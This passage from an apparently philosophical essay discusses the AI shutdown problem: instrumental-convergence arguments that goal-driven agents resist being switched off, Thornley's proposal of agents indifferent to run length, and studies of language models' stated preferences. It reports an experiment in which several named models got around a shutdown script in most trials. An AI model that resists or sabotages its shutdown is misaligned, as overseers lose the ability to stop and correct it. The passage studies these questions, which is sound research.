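The argument also resembles Scotus's claim that whatever acts of necessity removes what impedes it, but for Omohundro and Bostrom, the maximiser removes obstacles because doing so is useful to its goal. It will leave an obstacle alone if removing it would result in fewer paperclips. It might even give up its goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) imagines a more powerful AI that kidnaps the maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the maximiser has a reason to stop wanting paperclips.

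### Replies to the argument

Critics have mostly accepted that a maximiser of this kind would have these reasons, but have asked how much this implies about real systems. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considered agents with randomly selected desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he found biases towards certain choices, including keeping one's desires, but no guarantees. It responds that for many goals we need no general claim about random desires. For example, an agent whose task is to keep a greenhouse warm until spring will fail if someone switches it off in January.

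That shows that the agent loses something by being switched off, but not that this loss outweighs everything else. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Staying on would then serve some of its goals and frustrate others, so we cannot tell what it will do until we know its goals and how much weight each has. He compares such an agent to an obedient dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found than not eat it, but would rather drop it if its owner says so.

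Mathematical versions of the argument face a similar problem. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about what agents would do under most rearrangements of their values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that such results are of little use for predicting how an agent with particular values will behave. Thorstad criticises a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar because it assumes that every goal that fits an agent's training is equally likely. He says that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably also leave an unattended albino snake alone.

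These are good replies to the claim that nearly any capable agent will resist shutdown, but they do not help with an agent that has only one fixed goal, or whose other goals are weak. In these cases, some researchers want to change the structure of the agent's preferences.

### Preferences with gaps about time

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. The agent may prefer making five paperclips in two steps to making three in two steps, but it has no preference between any two-step run and any three-step run, however many paperclips each produces. This lack of preference is a gap rather than a tie, because adding a paperclip to one of the runs does not make the agent prefer it. Thornley uses "prefer" to mean only that the agent reliably chooses one option over the other.

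In practice an agent cannot be sure how long it will run, so it chooses between gambles. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips knows that people want to switch it off, and resisting them costs it one paperclip:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of running for one step | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips in that case | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of running for two steps | 0.1 | 0.9 |
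| Paperclips in that case | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of run. If it runs for one step, allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip and resisting gives it 0. If it runs for two, allowing shutdown gives it 3 and resisting gives it 2. Resisting is worse in both cases. Its only advantage is that it makes the longer run more likely, and the agent does not prefer the longer run, so it allows shutdown.

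Thornley explains why the agent would not give anything up to get the longer run by describing an ice-cream shop where a spinning wheel decides your flavour. If you have no preference between any of the flavours, you will not bribe the shop assistant to bias the wheel.

A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raises the worry that an agent with gaps in its preferences might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop its operators from changing that plan. Thornley answers that a competent agent gives every length of run some chance, whatever it does. It is therefore always choosing between gambles like those in the table, and will not give anything up to change those chances.

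Thorstad objects that the agent reasons like a tax dodger. The tax dodger says that either you will go to jail for not paying or you won't, and in both cases you will be better off if you keep the money. This is bad reasoning because paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, Thornley's agent ignores that its own action can give it more time to do good. Thorstad discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button gives them more time. The agents learned to be nearly neutral about how long the game lasts. In one of Thorstad's examples, a neutral agent takes the short game half the time, however many coins the longer game offers.

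Thornley had already considered a case like the tax dodger's, in which a man demands ten dollars to protect your car. You should pay, because you would rather lose ten dollars and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a broken one. Thornley's agent has no such preference for the longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. This answers the objection that the agent reasons badly, but not the complaint about lost coins. If people want an agent to take extra time when it can, neutrality is a real drawback, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without neutrality.

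Thornley limits this drawback by showing that his agents can still invest. He gives the agent a utility function for each length of run, and the agent adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is. Suppose one action earns its user $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, while another earns nothing at the first step and $3 at the second. The first action scores 1 for a one-step run and 1 for a two-step run, a total of 2. The second scores 0 and 3, a total of 3, so the agent chooses the second action and invests.

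Adding up scores also lets the agent rank gambles that cover the same run lengths, which are the only options Thornley expects a competent agent to face. Its preference gaps are between whole runs of different lengths, so they may never leave it undecided in its actual decisions. They also differ from the gap between a legal and a musical career, because the musician has a reason to choose each career, while Thornley's agent has only lost a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley wants the agent to allow shutdown every time, and his proposal does not require the agent to be free.

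Thornley admits that the agent could still resist shutdown in some situations. It might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Or it might treat surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make ten paperclips at the second step instead of two. By the adding rule, resisting would then score 10 and allowing shutdown only 4. Thornley replies that a feebler attempt at resistance would take fewer resources and, if it worked, would be stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer an attempt that almost certainly fails.

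### What language models say they prefer

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so researchers infer its preferences from its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that a model would choose each outcome in a pair.

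They then fitted a model in which an outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and some random variation σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises as *x* pulls ahead.

Larger models fitted this description better. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1 per cent of triples. If a model had answered by tossing coins, a quarter of the triples would have been circular. This is strong evidence of ordered preferences, at least in answers to short questions of this kind. In the research Andrews cites, however, money pumps exploited language models' circular preferences, so a model's consistency may depend on the task.

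The evidence about completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively a model answered and treated greater decisiveness as a sign that it could rank more outcomes. But the model had no option to answer that two outcomes were incomparable. If a model chooses each of two outcomes half the time, it may rank them equally, be unable to compare them, or just favour whichever comes first. Improving one outcome slightly would help distinguish the first two cases, as it did for the musician.

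The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Their preferences therefore predict much of what they say, but in many cases they named something else.

Inconsistent answers do not show that a model was free, nor do consistent ones show that anything compelled it. A roulette wheel gives inconsistent results but chooses nothing. A thermostat is perfectly consistent and, in List's view, also chooses nothing, yet List himself freely orders the same kind of drink every time. To apply Aquinas's test, we would have to know what produces the model's answers and whether the model can reassess it.

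Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which the models' preferences had reversed. Larger models rated these futures lower when the reversal affected a stronger preference, as we would expect from Omohundro's argument. But the researchers say this does not show that models actively resist changes to their values, since a model may rate a future badly and do nothing to prevent it.

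As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

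Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers gave the reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system would replace the model. These results suggest that the models had been trying to finish their task, and are evidence against a fixed drive to stay on, at least in this setting. The results don't show whether the models weighed the reason and could have rejected it. Aquinas says that commands and punishments move both people and animals, but only people can accept or refuse them by a judgment of reason. A model that complies every time could be accepting the command by such a judgment, or it could be moved as an animal is.
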